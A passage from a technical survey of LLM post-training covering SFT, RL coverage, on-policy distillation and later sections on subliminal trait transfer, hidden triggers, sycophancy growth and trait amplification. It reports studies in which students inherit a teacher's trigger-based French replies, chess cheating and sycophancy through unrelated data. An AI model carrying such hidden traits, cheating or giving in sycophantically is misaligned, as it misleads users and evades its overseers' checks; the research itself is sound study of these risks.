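where $T$ is the length of the solution and $\gamma$ is a discount of 0.999. If 50 tokens remain and the student gives each of them 95% of the teacher's probability, the weight is about 0.07. Limits on the ratios keep the product from vanishing or exploding over long solutions. The weight depends on what comes after the token, and this seems to matter. When the team weighted each token by its own ratio alone, average mathematics scores after RL fell for three of four model sizes.

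In mathematics, PEAR raised average accuracy after reinforcement learning (RL) from 28% to 33% for a small Qwen 2.5 maths model, from 39% to 43% for Qwen3-4B and from 35% to 41% for Qwen3-8B. It did not always improve the score after supervised fine-tuning, before RL.

The gain was far larger, from 14% to 39%, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek R1's solutions. On the AIME 2025 competition, that model's pass@8 rose from 5% to 35%. Much of this gain probably came from PEAR doing less damage than ordinary SFT. The model solved 1% of AIME 2024 problems on an average attempt after ordinary SFT and RL, compared with 14% after PEAR and RL. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports 39.3% on the same competition for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on distilled data and then with RL. The settings differ,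 but more SFT on another teacher's solutions seems to have been a poor choice for this model with either loss. The gains of four to six points are a better guide to what PEAR adds.

Each team used the same RL recipe for every model it compared, so a lower final score could mean that a model learns more slowly rather than that its best achievable score is lower.

### Variety lost during SFT

Dang and colleagues measured pass@k throughout SFT of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B, using ten passes over 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems. Single-attempt accuracy kept improving, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. On GSM8K, Gemma's 100 sampled solutions to each problem became more alike in their final answers, arithmetic and wording. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, an earlier account of the work, reports that the lost pass@k "fails to recover" with RL or self-improvement.

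They also proved that RL would not restore variety in a simple case where a model chooses among several equally good strategies and one bad one. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, any good strategy that gets ahead by chance receives more reward, and its share grows until the model uses only that strategy. With the penalty, the good strategies keep their original proportions, as the closed-form solution implies. For example, if SFT leaves a model using strategy A 99 times as often as strategy B, RL with the penalty can eliminate the bad strategy, but the ratio of A to B stays at 99 to 1.

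One remedy is to average the weights of an early and a late SFT checkpoint. The averaged model matched or beat the late checkpoint's accuracy and kept much of the early checkpoint's pass@k. RL from the averaged model reached higher accuracy with less data than RL from either checkpoint.

The fall in pass@k may occur mostly with small models and narrow data. When Dang and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 114,000 mathematics, science and coding solutions from DeepSeek R1, pass@k at 16 and 32 kept rising, though more slowly than accuracy. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared RL-trained models with their starting points and found no consistent collapse. Pass@5 and pass@10 mostly rose, and where they fell, single-attempt accuracy usually fell too. However, ten attempts may be too few to reveal a loss of rare solutions.

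Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of diversity through the SFT, DPO and RL stages of Olmo 3 7B. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

| Version of Olmo 3 7B | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
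|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL only, no SFT or DPO | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Karouzos and colleagues link the thinking model's large early loss of variety to its SFT data, which came from just two teachers. The instruct model's SFT started from the thinking model's SFT checkpoint and used answers from a wider range of sources. On the median task, the instruct model regained 40% of the lost variety. So more SFT on better-mixed data can restore some of the variety that RL may not bring back.

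Coverage does not always fall when a model's answers differ less in meaning. On GSM8K, the pretrained model and all the models trained from it solved between 94% and 97% of problems within 16 attempts. The thinking model was far more reliable, solving 93% in one attempt, compared with 56% for the pretrained model.

### Whether RL adds abilities or concentrates them

Lost coverage matters more if RL can only make existing solutions more frequent, because the starting model's coverage then limits the final model's accuracy. If RL can also find new solutions, starting with narrower coverage only slows training.

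The case that the starting model sets a ceiling on RL comes mainly from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared RL-trained models with their starting models on mathematics, coding and visual problems. The RL models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter pretrained model led its RL-trained version by about nine percentage points when each had 128 attempts per problem. In one of the team's own RL runs, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

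Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. For 24 of 25 GSM8K problems that the pretrained model solved less than 5% of the time, at least one of its solutions used valid reasoning. The pretrained model also assigned the RL model's solutions about the same probability as its own more typical ones. These results are good evidence that RL, as researchers practised it in early 2025, mostly made models better at producing solutions they could already reach, but weaker evidence about what RL can do with more training or harder problems.

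NVIDIA researchers responded by training for longer. According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, their method, ProRL, showed that thousands of additional RL steps could expand what a model can solve. In a related NVIDIA report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the team started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 and trained it on 136,000 tasks in five areas over eight successive runs. When progress stalled, they replaced the reference model with a copy of the current model, which let the model move further from its starting point.

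NVIDIA reports that ProRL raised accuracy by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These are single-attempt scores, so they don't show whether coverage grew. The large gain on puzzles suggests that RL adds most where earlier training left the most to learn. NVIDIA also reports that as training continued, ProRL's gains eventually shrank and performance sometimes began to fall.

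### RL without SFT

Developers can avoid any damage from SFT by skipping it and applying RL directly to a pretrained model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known model trained this way. But DeepSeek put a round of SFT first when it trained the full DeepSeek-R1. Kang and colleagues contrast DeepSeek's position that some initial SFT is necessary with a warning in Meta's Llama 4 report that too much may constrain RL.

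Whether skipping SFT works seems to depend on the task. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* found that direct RL steadily improved the pretrained Qwen 2.5 32B. But when Zhang and colleagues tested the pretrained Qwen3-8B on a set of logic puzzles, it reached 15.0% with direct RL, 53.3% with ordinary SFT on other puzzles before RL, and 61.7% with PEAR instead of ordinary SFT. Pretraining data contains much mathematics and probably far fewer puzzles of this kind, so the pretrained model may seldom have found a correct solution for RL to reinforce.

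Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) studied this more systematically in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved checkpoints along the way, and trained each checkpoint with RL, SFT, or SFT followed by RL. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct RL raised GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to about 18%. That figure excludes runs that failed to improve, as happened with some random seeds at the earliest checkpoints.

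Direct RL raised both single-attempt accuracy and pass@32. When SFT came first, RL raised accuracy but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that SFT, not RL, constrains exploration.

Their results support a milder reading, that RL added less to pass@32 after SFT because SFT had already raised it a great deal. Once pretraining had reached 10 billion tokens, RL with and without prior SFT finished about level on that measure. The SFT set in this comparison also had only one solution per problem. With all of the available solutions, about 23 per problem, SFT alone gave a higher pass@8 and pass@32 than either RL route, so varying the SFT data improved coverage more than skipping SFT did.

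Yue and colleagues' mathematics models also complicate this conclusion, because they lost coverage even though they had no SFT before RL. However, the pretrained models were much stronger and could already write long, reflective solutions, so they may have resembled Bansal and colleagues' SFT models in this respect. Yue and colleagues also sampled far more often, and a crossing point at 100 attempts would not appear in results that stop at 32.

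On the harder problems in MATH, direct RL did worse than SFT until Bansal and colleagues added 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to pretraining. A model four times as large scored higher but did not gain more from RL.

### Gains and losses behind the same average

Several papers from 2026 suggest that both sides of the dispute are partly right, because RL makes some problems solvable while making others unsolvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems a model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during RL. Over time, losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains.

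Some of that movement would happen by chance, without any training. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has about a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts in one test, and about a 40% chance of solving the problem at least once in a fresh 256. When the team updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the starting model's, which is harder to explain by chance.

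*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports a similar trade-off, in which learning hard problems expands what a model can solve but causes it to forget easier ones. The model forgets less on unfamiliar tasks, so pass@k can rise on those while falling on the tasks it has practised most. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) presents a method for preserving a model's ability to solve problems it solved occasionally before RL. Most of the method's advantage over ordinary RL came from preserving this ability. The evidence covers one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

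The same numbers can also support either side. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) report that RL raised accuracy from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge. The model could solve nearly all of the problems within 256 attempts before RL, but the rise in pass@256 is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. Bangera and Gupta's stronger evidence that RL concentrates existing ability is that the model's ability to represent reasoning errors internally barely changed over 13 checkpoints.

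Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect of reinforcement learning (RL) depends on what the starting model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, RL makes them more frequent. If it has the necessary skills but rarely combines them, RL can teach the combination, provided that the model occasionally succeeds by chance. If it lacks the skills, it needs other training first.

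Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One rotates the digits, and the other adds three to the first digit. Each problem requires a sequence of two to four operations that includes both. Qu used SFT to teach small models either rotation alone or both operations, then gave some of them 100 or 300 examples of combined problems. All the models then went through the same RL. The table shows the results for two of the three models, in percent.

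| Model and SFT data | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@64 before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, both operations | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, both, 100 combined | 6.4 | 18.0 | 45.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, both, 300 combined | 75.1 | 89.3 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, both operations | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, both, 100 combined | 4.6 | 7.3 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
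| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rotation, 300 combined | 0.5 | 9.3 | 39.9 | 55.1 |

The models that had learned both operations performed each one almost perfectly, but without combined examples these two models never solved a test problem, and RL did not improve them. A hundred combined examples were enough for RL to work. RL then raised both accuracy and pass@64, so in this range it expanded the set of problems the models could solve. Qwen3-1.7B started higher, and most of its gain was in accuracy.

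The last two rows show a small reversal of the kind Kang and colleagues describe. The model with 4.6% accuracy finished behind the one with 0.5%, which had a slightly higher pass@64. Their pass@64 scores differed by only about three problems out of 150, so the comparison is more an illustration than a test.

A third model, Gemma 3 1B, had also scored zero on the test problems before training on any combined examples, but RL raised its score to 47.6%. Qu later found that the model had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Pass@k on a benchmark can therefore miss the rare successes that get RL started, so it is safer to measure pass@k on the RL problems.

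### What this means for choosing SFT data

SFT data for a model that will go on to RL should leave the model able to solve a wide range of problems at least occasionally. It helps to include several different solutions to each problem, vary their length, and stop training before the model starts to memorise them. A developer can't see any of this in an accuracy score. Measuring pass@64 takes a lot of compute, but much less than several RL runs. A short trial of RL is less reliable than it seems. Kang and colleagues point out that the model that improves fastest at first may not finish highest.

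Variety in a model's answers is only useful if some of them are correct. Raising the sampling temperature makes answers more varied, but Dang and colleagues found that it also makes them less accurate, whereas averaging checkpoints made them both more varied and more accurate.

These findings should also apply to preference tuning when the pairs are made from the model's own answers, because a judge has little basis for preferring one answer over another if they are nearly identical. The findings matter less when other models write the pairs, as in Geng and colleagues' experiments.

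Measuring coverage is also harder when no program can check the answers. A developer could sample 64 answers, score them with a reward model and take the highest score, but a high score could mean either that the SFT model can produce good answers or that the reward model overrates one of the samples.

There is little direct evidence on whether SFT scores predict the result of preference tuning any better than they predict the result of RL. Kang and colleagues leave DPO for later work, and Djuhera and colleagues compared only three SFT datasets before and after DPO, which is too few to tell.

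Karouzos and colleagues' results suggest that preference scores may not reflect a loss of variety. On creative writing prompts, 16 stories from the pretrained Olmo 3 model amounted to about seven distinct ones by their measure, while those from the finished thinking and instruct models amounted to fewer than three. A judge still preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. On prompts about contested topics, the thinking model lost 78% of its variety. A range of answers to such questions may be valuable in itself, even if it doesn't help later training.

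## Distillation: what passes from the model that wrote the data

Many of the self-improving models described so far had help from a stronger one. In the experiments with medical exam questions, a round of self-training added 6.2 points to a model that had first learned from DeepSeek R1's solutions, but only 1.1 points to one that had first learned from its own. The more a gain depends on such help, the less it applies to developers of the strongest models, who have no better model to train theirs on.

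### Where a stronger model can enter

Outside help can come in at five points, and a study may control for one of them while leaving the others open.

| Point of entry | Example | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Llama 2-Chat 70B wrote the prompts for Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model | Let the student write the prompts, or use the same prompts in every run |
| SFT answers | OpenAI models wrote the UltraChat answers that SPIN imitates | Train on the student's own answers to the same prompts |
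| Preference pairs | Qwen 3 32B wrote the chosen answers for Olmo 3's thinking models | Build the pairs from the student's own answers |
| Labels | GPT-4o compared the answers in Zhang's small version of Constitutional AI | Run SFT on the judge's own answers, or make the teacher and the judge the same model |
| Evaluation | Claude 2 helped Yuan and colleagues decide when to stop training | Use tests with known answers, or a judge unrelated to the teacher |

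Prompts pass less information to the student than answers do, but they determine which skills it practises. Choosing a checkpoint passes on even less, though it can allow a run to be reported as a gain when its performance rose and later fell.

### Telling transfer from self-improvement

The cleanest control changes only the teacher, the model that writes the training data. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count letters, then had it answer 11,000 everyday instructions. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, and its letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A copy trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts scored 26.6%.

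Write $s_0$ for the student's starting score, $s_T$ for its score after training on the teacher's answers, and $s_S$ for its score after the same training on answers from the unchanged student. The gain then splits into two parts:

$$s_T-s_0=(s_S-s_0)+(s_T-s_S).$$

The first bracket is the change without outside help, here a loss of 0.7 points. The second is what the teacher added, 17.5 points. All of the gain was transfer from the teacher, even though the answers had nothing to do with counting letters.

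Studies of self-training rarely include such a run. The medical experiment comes closest, and it shows that the split can mislead if a developer applies it to only one stage. The two students performed about equally after SFT, and the teacher's contribution appeared only when they began to train on their own answers. A developer who measured only the last stage would have credited all 6.2 points to self-improvement.

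A model can still make some gains without a stronger one. Fang and colleagues trained a small Llama model using majority votes on problems it wrote itself, and its MATH score rose five points over three rounds.

Training on a judge's preference labels should be compared with SFT on answers written by the same judge, to see whether the comparisons add anything. SFT on GPT-4's answers was the baseline that undercut the early claims for AI feedback. The final evaluation needs a different model, or answers that a program can check, because a judge may score models trained on its own labels or answers too highly. No published pipeline seems to have gone through all of these checks, so we can't yet estimate how much reported self-improvement is transfer.

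### How on-policy distillation works

Ordinary distillation trains a student on text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. The student answers a prompt, the teacher reads the answer and gives its own probability for every token in it, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right],$$

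where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. This is the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, which researchers call reverse KL.

In practice, each token gets a reward of $\log\pi_T-\log\pi_\theta$. If the student gave a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the reward is 0.59. If the teacher gives it only 0.05, the reward is −2.3. This feedback is far more detailed than in RL with checkable rewards, which gives one score for a whole solution. It also covers the mistakes that the student actually makes, but the loss does not depend on whether the answer is right.

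*Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that on-policy distillation is a special case of the penalised reward problem behind DPO, with reward $\log(\pi_T/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $\beta = 1$. The reference model then cancels, so the exact solution is the teacher itself. In theory, on-policy distillation therefore has the same upper limit as imitation by SFT.

### Do students stop at the teacher's level?

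Three studies from 2026 tested this on different kinds of student. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) distilled Qwen3-8B into three smaller Qwen3 models on mathematics. Yang and colleagues compared a large teacher with one the same size as the student, which they made by applying RL to a copy of the student. *Beyond the Teacher* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on multi-step tasks, such as finding and heating an apple in a simulated house. The table gives the percentage of problems or tasks solved. Every row uses standard on-policy distillation.

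| Study | Student, teacher and test | Before | After | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Solving Without Stopping* | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, mathematics with direct answers | 42.7 | 54.9 | 59.5 |
| *Solving Without Stopping* | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, mathematics with direct answers | 4.8 | 32.8 | 59.5 |
| *Solving Without Stopping* | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, mathematics with long reasoning | 53.2 | 65.1 | 85.7 |
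| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, competition mathematics | 15.4 | 42.6 | 59.7 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, RL-trained copy of the student, competition mathematics | 15.4 | 46.5 | 46.0 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Gemma 4 E4B, Gemma 4 31B, household tasks | 16.5 | 73.7 | 68.9 |

In mathematics, students performed worse than a larger teacher, and the smallest students were furthest behind. A student the same size as its teacher matched it. *On-Policy Transition Distillation* (You, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shortfall when merging the skills of specialists in three areas into one student. The standard method closed about 75% of the gap between student and teachers, and a variant that also matched how predictions change from layer to layer closed about 90%.

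*Solving Without Stopping* describes another limit, set by the student. In all 27 combinations of student, training route and benchmark, accuracy after distillation stayed below the starting student's coverage, the share of problems it had solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts. Problems the student had never solved contributed at most an eighth of the gain. This resembles the coverage limit on RL. However, students reached only 50% to 87% of the limit, and coverage itself sometimes grew. The 4-billion-parameter student's coverage of AIME 2026 rose from 40% to 70%.

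Small students also failed to learn when to stop reasoning. Early in training, their answers began running to the length limit, often after they had written the right value without presenting it as the answer. The teacher only scored the student's text and could not demonstrate a better place to end, so it could have corrected this only by giving a high probability to stopping somewhere in that text. Along a typical runaway answer, that probability never rose above about one in ten million.

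The household tasks are the exception. The Gemma student finished above its teacher on them, but its score had peaked at 82.8% partway through training before falling to 73.7%. Zhong and colleagues found this rise and fall in nine of 11 runs and attribute it to the student gaining and losing skills at different speeds. Suppose a task needs two correct decisions. The teacher makes each correctly 83% of the time, so it completes 69% of tasks. The student makes one correctly 99% of the time and the other 10% of the time, so it completes about 10%. If training raises the weak decision to 83% before the strong one declines much, the student briefly completes about 82% of tasks. Further training then lowers the strong decision to 83% as well, and the student loses its advantage over the teacher.

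The records of the runs fit this account. At their peaks, the two main students solved 57% of the tasks that their teachers usually failed. As the students later declined, nearly all the decisive actions that became rarer were ones the teacher gave a low probability. Choosing the peak after the fact slightly overstates it, but the nine-point fall is large. The student therefore surpassed its teacher by adding its own skill to what it had copied.

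The team's remedy stops the teacher from correcting actions in successful attempts. Students trained this way scored up to 20 points higher than their teachers. The remedy requires checking whether each task succeeded, so some of that gain comes from information the teacher did not supply.

### Extrapolating past the teacher

Yang and colleagues tried to pass the teacher without a check of that kind, by raising the weight $\lambda$ on the reward above 1. The exact solution becomes

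$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

This continues in the direction from the reference model to the teacher, much as delta learning follows the direction from a weak model to a better one. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time and the teacher 60%. With $\lambda=1.25$, the student would solve it 70% of the time. But if the reference model solves it 60% of the time and the teacher only 40%, the student would drop to 35%.

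With the same-size teacher, $\lambda=1.25$ raised the student's average from 46.5 to 48.0, two points above the teacher. Training the teacher with RL for another 100 steps raised its average only to 46.9. Setting $\lambda=1.5$ sometimes made training unstable. With the 30-billion-parameter teacher, extrapolation raised the 4-billion-parameter student's average more, from 42.6 to 45.3, but the student was still far below the teacher's 59.7.

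The case where the student won is special because its teacher was the same model after RL with checkable rewards. The whole improvement from 15.4 to 48.0 therefore began with a program that checked answers, and no larger model taught the student during this training.

### Skills pass more easily than facts

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) separated the facts a teacher might pass on from the skills. The facts were 25 random tables, each giving an output digit for every pair of input digits. A model could not work out one entry from the others, so it had to learn each one. The student learned 20 of the tables and how to apply them in a simple chain. One teacher then learned the other five tables. Another learned to apply the first 20 tables in branching calculations, where the model has to hold one result while it works out another.

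Across four models, students of the second teacher solved an average of 79.1% of branching problems with structures they had never seen. Students trained on the same prompts with the unchanged student as teacher solved 0.7%. Students of the first teacher answered only 13.1% of single questions about the new tables, and solved 0.5% of problems in which every step used a new table. In tests outside the artificial task, distillation raised competition mathematics scores by 6.5 points but did not improve recall of recent facts.

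Changing the loss from reverse KL to forward KL restored much of the missing transfer. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, whereas reverse KL weights it by the student's. If the student gives the right token probability 0.001 and the teacher gives it 0.9, with a single alternative taking the rest in each case, the gradient pushing up the right token's logit is about 0.9 under forward KL and 0.009 under reverse KL. Reverse KL, the usual loss, therefore does very little to teach a student a fact it almost never writes.

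The choice between forward and reverse KL may also explain part of the disagreement over whether distillation can teach a student to solve problems it could not already solve. *Solving Without Stopping* used a version of reverse KL and found little improvement on such problems. Zhong and colleagues used forward KL, and in one household task the probability of a necessary action rose from less than 0.0001 to 0.87 in 15 updates. The tasks differed too, and nobody has swapped the losses between the two experiments.

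A student can learn more than correct answers from a teacher's data, and it can improve even when the data contains none. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) trained students on problems that the teacher could not solve at all, and a teacher with further post-training still improved them. A teacher trained by the same recipe as the student gave no benefit, even on problems it always solved. The paper proposes that students learn where the teacher is certain and where it is not. Developers therefore can't rule out transfer by checking that the teacher knew none of the answers.

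The strongest teacher doesn't always help the student most. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared four teachers for a 1.7-billion-parameter student, and the teacher with the highest scores helped least. This matches the findings on small students in SFT, although in this case the student wrote all the training text itself.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher's preferences from data that never mentions them, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and train the student on the rest with SFT. When asked for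 its favourite animal, the student sometimes says "cat", although it has never seen the instruction.

The main condition is that the teacher and student start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried three animals with an Olmo teacher and a Qwen student, then the other way round. The student never named the animal noticeably more often than before. But *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found weak transfer between different base models.

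*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises two findings about what causes subliminal learning. The effect depends on a few positions where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens, and masking these positions mostly removes it. Instructing the teacher to love an animal also acts much like adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, and the student learns a similar vector. That would explain why the two models need to share a base model, since the same vector would have a different effect in a network with different weights.

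Researchers disagree about how easily the effect occurs in normal training. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter, and not when they trained all the weights. The effect also weakened or vanished when the test used a different system prompt from the training data. Feng and colleagues dispute that the effect is specific to LoRA. When they tuned the learning rate for each adapter size, the smallest adapters transferred the preference best, whereas Nief and colleagues had found that medium-sized ones did. With about 26,000 examples, the student named cats 87% of the time with the smallest adapter and only 3% with full training, which fits Nief and colleagues' finding that full training doesn't produce the effect. But full training did pass on the preference when Feng and colleagues used far more data. Developers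 usually have far more data too, so small tests that find no effect with full training are weak evidence that it won't occur in practice.

Skills can pass from teacher to student, as can simple traits like liking cats, which a short instruction can produce. In Dubiński and colleagues' best letter-counting set-up, the student reached 59.8% accuracy, against 95.2% for the teacher. They also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on number sequences from this teacher answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never on prompts with men's names. In a third experiment, students of a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

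In all of these cases, the student fell short of the teacher, and the more complex traits often transferred only when the student trained on the teacher's token probabilities, not just its text. On-policy distillation also uses those probabilities. In a self-improvement loop, the model that writes the data and the model that learns from it always share a base model, so removing suspicious answers may not stop a trait from passing to the next version.

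### Sycophancy from neutral preference pairs

Sycophancy grew during a real training pipeline, that of Olmo 3 7B. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measures sycophancy by asking a model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answers correctly, then objecting with lines such as "Are you sure?" The sycophancy rate, the share of cases in which the model switches to a wrong answer, was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after RL.

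Olmo 3's preference data for this model contained two main kinds of pair. The delta-learning pairs again set Qwen3-32B's answers against Qwen3-0.6B's. For the other half, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from those written by a pool of 23 models. DPO on the GPT-judged pairs alone gave a rate of 21.1%. DPO on the delta-learning pairs alone gave 38.1% in the detailed results, though the main text gives 35%.

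The proposed cause is the ratio between the sycophancy rates of the two models that wrote the answers. DPO favours whatever the chosen model does more often than the rejected one, and Qwen3-32B is sycophantic about 22 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. The team trained Olmo 3 on answers from 15 pairs of models, and the logarithm of the ratio explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy rates. Seven of the pairs appear below, with rates in percent.

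| Chosen model | Rejected model | Chosen model's rate | Rejected model's rate | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6 | 0.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-4B | 13.6 | 6.7 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | 13.6 | 5.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | 44.9 | 24.2 | 22.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | 46.4 | 27.1 | 17.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | 27.1 | 46.4 | 11.9 |
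| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 13.6 | 0.6 |

The student in the top row gave in almost three times as often as the more sycophantic of its two teachers. DPO had exaggerated the difference between the teachers, as it did with bold headings. Llama 3.1 8B was far more sycophantic than Qwen3-32B but produced a less sycophantic student, because the other teacher in its pair was sycophantic too.

Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so the gap in ability could be the real cause. The OLMo 2 pairs are evidence against this, because the smaller model is more sycophantic and preferring its answers gave the higher rate of sycophancy, though by only six points. Reversing the original Qwen pair nearly eliminated sycophancy but also cut the student's accuracy on MMLU from 56% to 39%, partly because the scoring program could not parse many of its answers.

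How the trait passes to the trained model remains unexplained. Only 4% of Olmo 3's preference data is multi-turn conversation, and the team found just 11 examples in which a user corrected a fact, none of them sycophantic. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method ranked as most responsible made little difference. SFT on the chosen answers alone raised the rate to 21.3%, so the rejected answers account for much of the increase. Drawing answers from many models seems to help, as it did for Curci and colleagues on ordinary benchmarks. In the original Tülu 3 recipe, which used a judge and answers from a mixed pool of models, DPO lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%.

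The effect occurs only with vague objections. When the user named a particular wrong option, the Olmo 3 model gave in about 97% of the time both before and after DPO.

### Do traits grow from one generation to the next?

A trait that passes from teacher to student could grow each time a model trains on its own output. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models one of seven traits, among them sycophancy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity. Each model then wrote the training data for the next. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly the answers showed the trait, from 1 to 100, and the team counted a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth generation or later as amplification.

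Under repeated SFT, where each generation started from the original model, traits mostly held steady or faded. A few runs amplified them, but not reliably. When the team repeated one such run on superstitious optimism with ten new random seeds, none reproduced the rise. For sycophancy, five of ten did. In a second setting, where the models wrote free-form documents instead of chat answers, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification, though these covered just three of the traits. Strong amplification usually came with a loss of coherence, and one optimistic model eventually wrote almost nothing but lucky emojis.

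With DPO, by contrast, traits grew reliably across many settings when training continued from the previous generation. The chosen answers came from the previous generation and the rejected ones from the original model. The model's answers stayed fairly coherent, though their sentences became very short. When each generation restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared.

The exact DPO solution suggests why. Suppose 10% of the original model's answers show a trait, 20% of the first trained model's do, and $\beta=1$. If training continues from the latest model, the share rises to 36% and then 74%. If it restarts from the original, the share stays at 20%. With a smaller $\beta$, the formula gives growth even with restarts, but real training stops well short of the exact solution. Roe and colleagues did see growth with restarts in one configuration, which used a large dataset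 and a learning rate that never fell.

The self-rewarding methods described earlier also continue from the previous model, and their answers steadily get longer, which looks like the same process. Their judge chooses between two answers from the current model, so a trait grows only if the judge tends to choose answers that show it. Roe and colleagues used small datasets and 12 test questions per trait, and a commercial pipeline could behave differently.

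### The dispute over unauthorised distillation

How far commercial developers depend on stronger models' data became a political question in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also called distillation a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use on their own models. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba, which develops Qwen. Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes an industry researcher who replied that distillation is common practice and that the charge was meant to hold back Chinese companies.

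The US government sided with Anthropic in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six companies and described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China warned of countermeasures, and that developers can also buy conversations from third parties, which is harder to stop. At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

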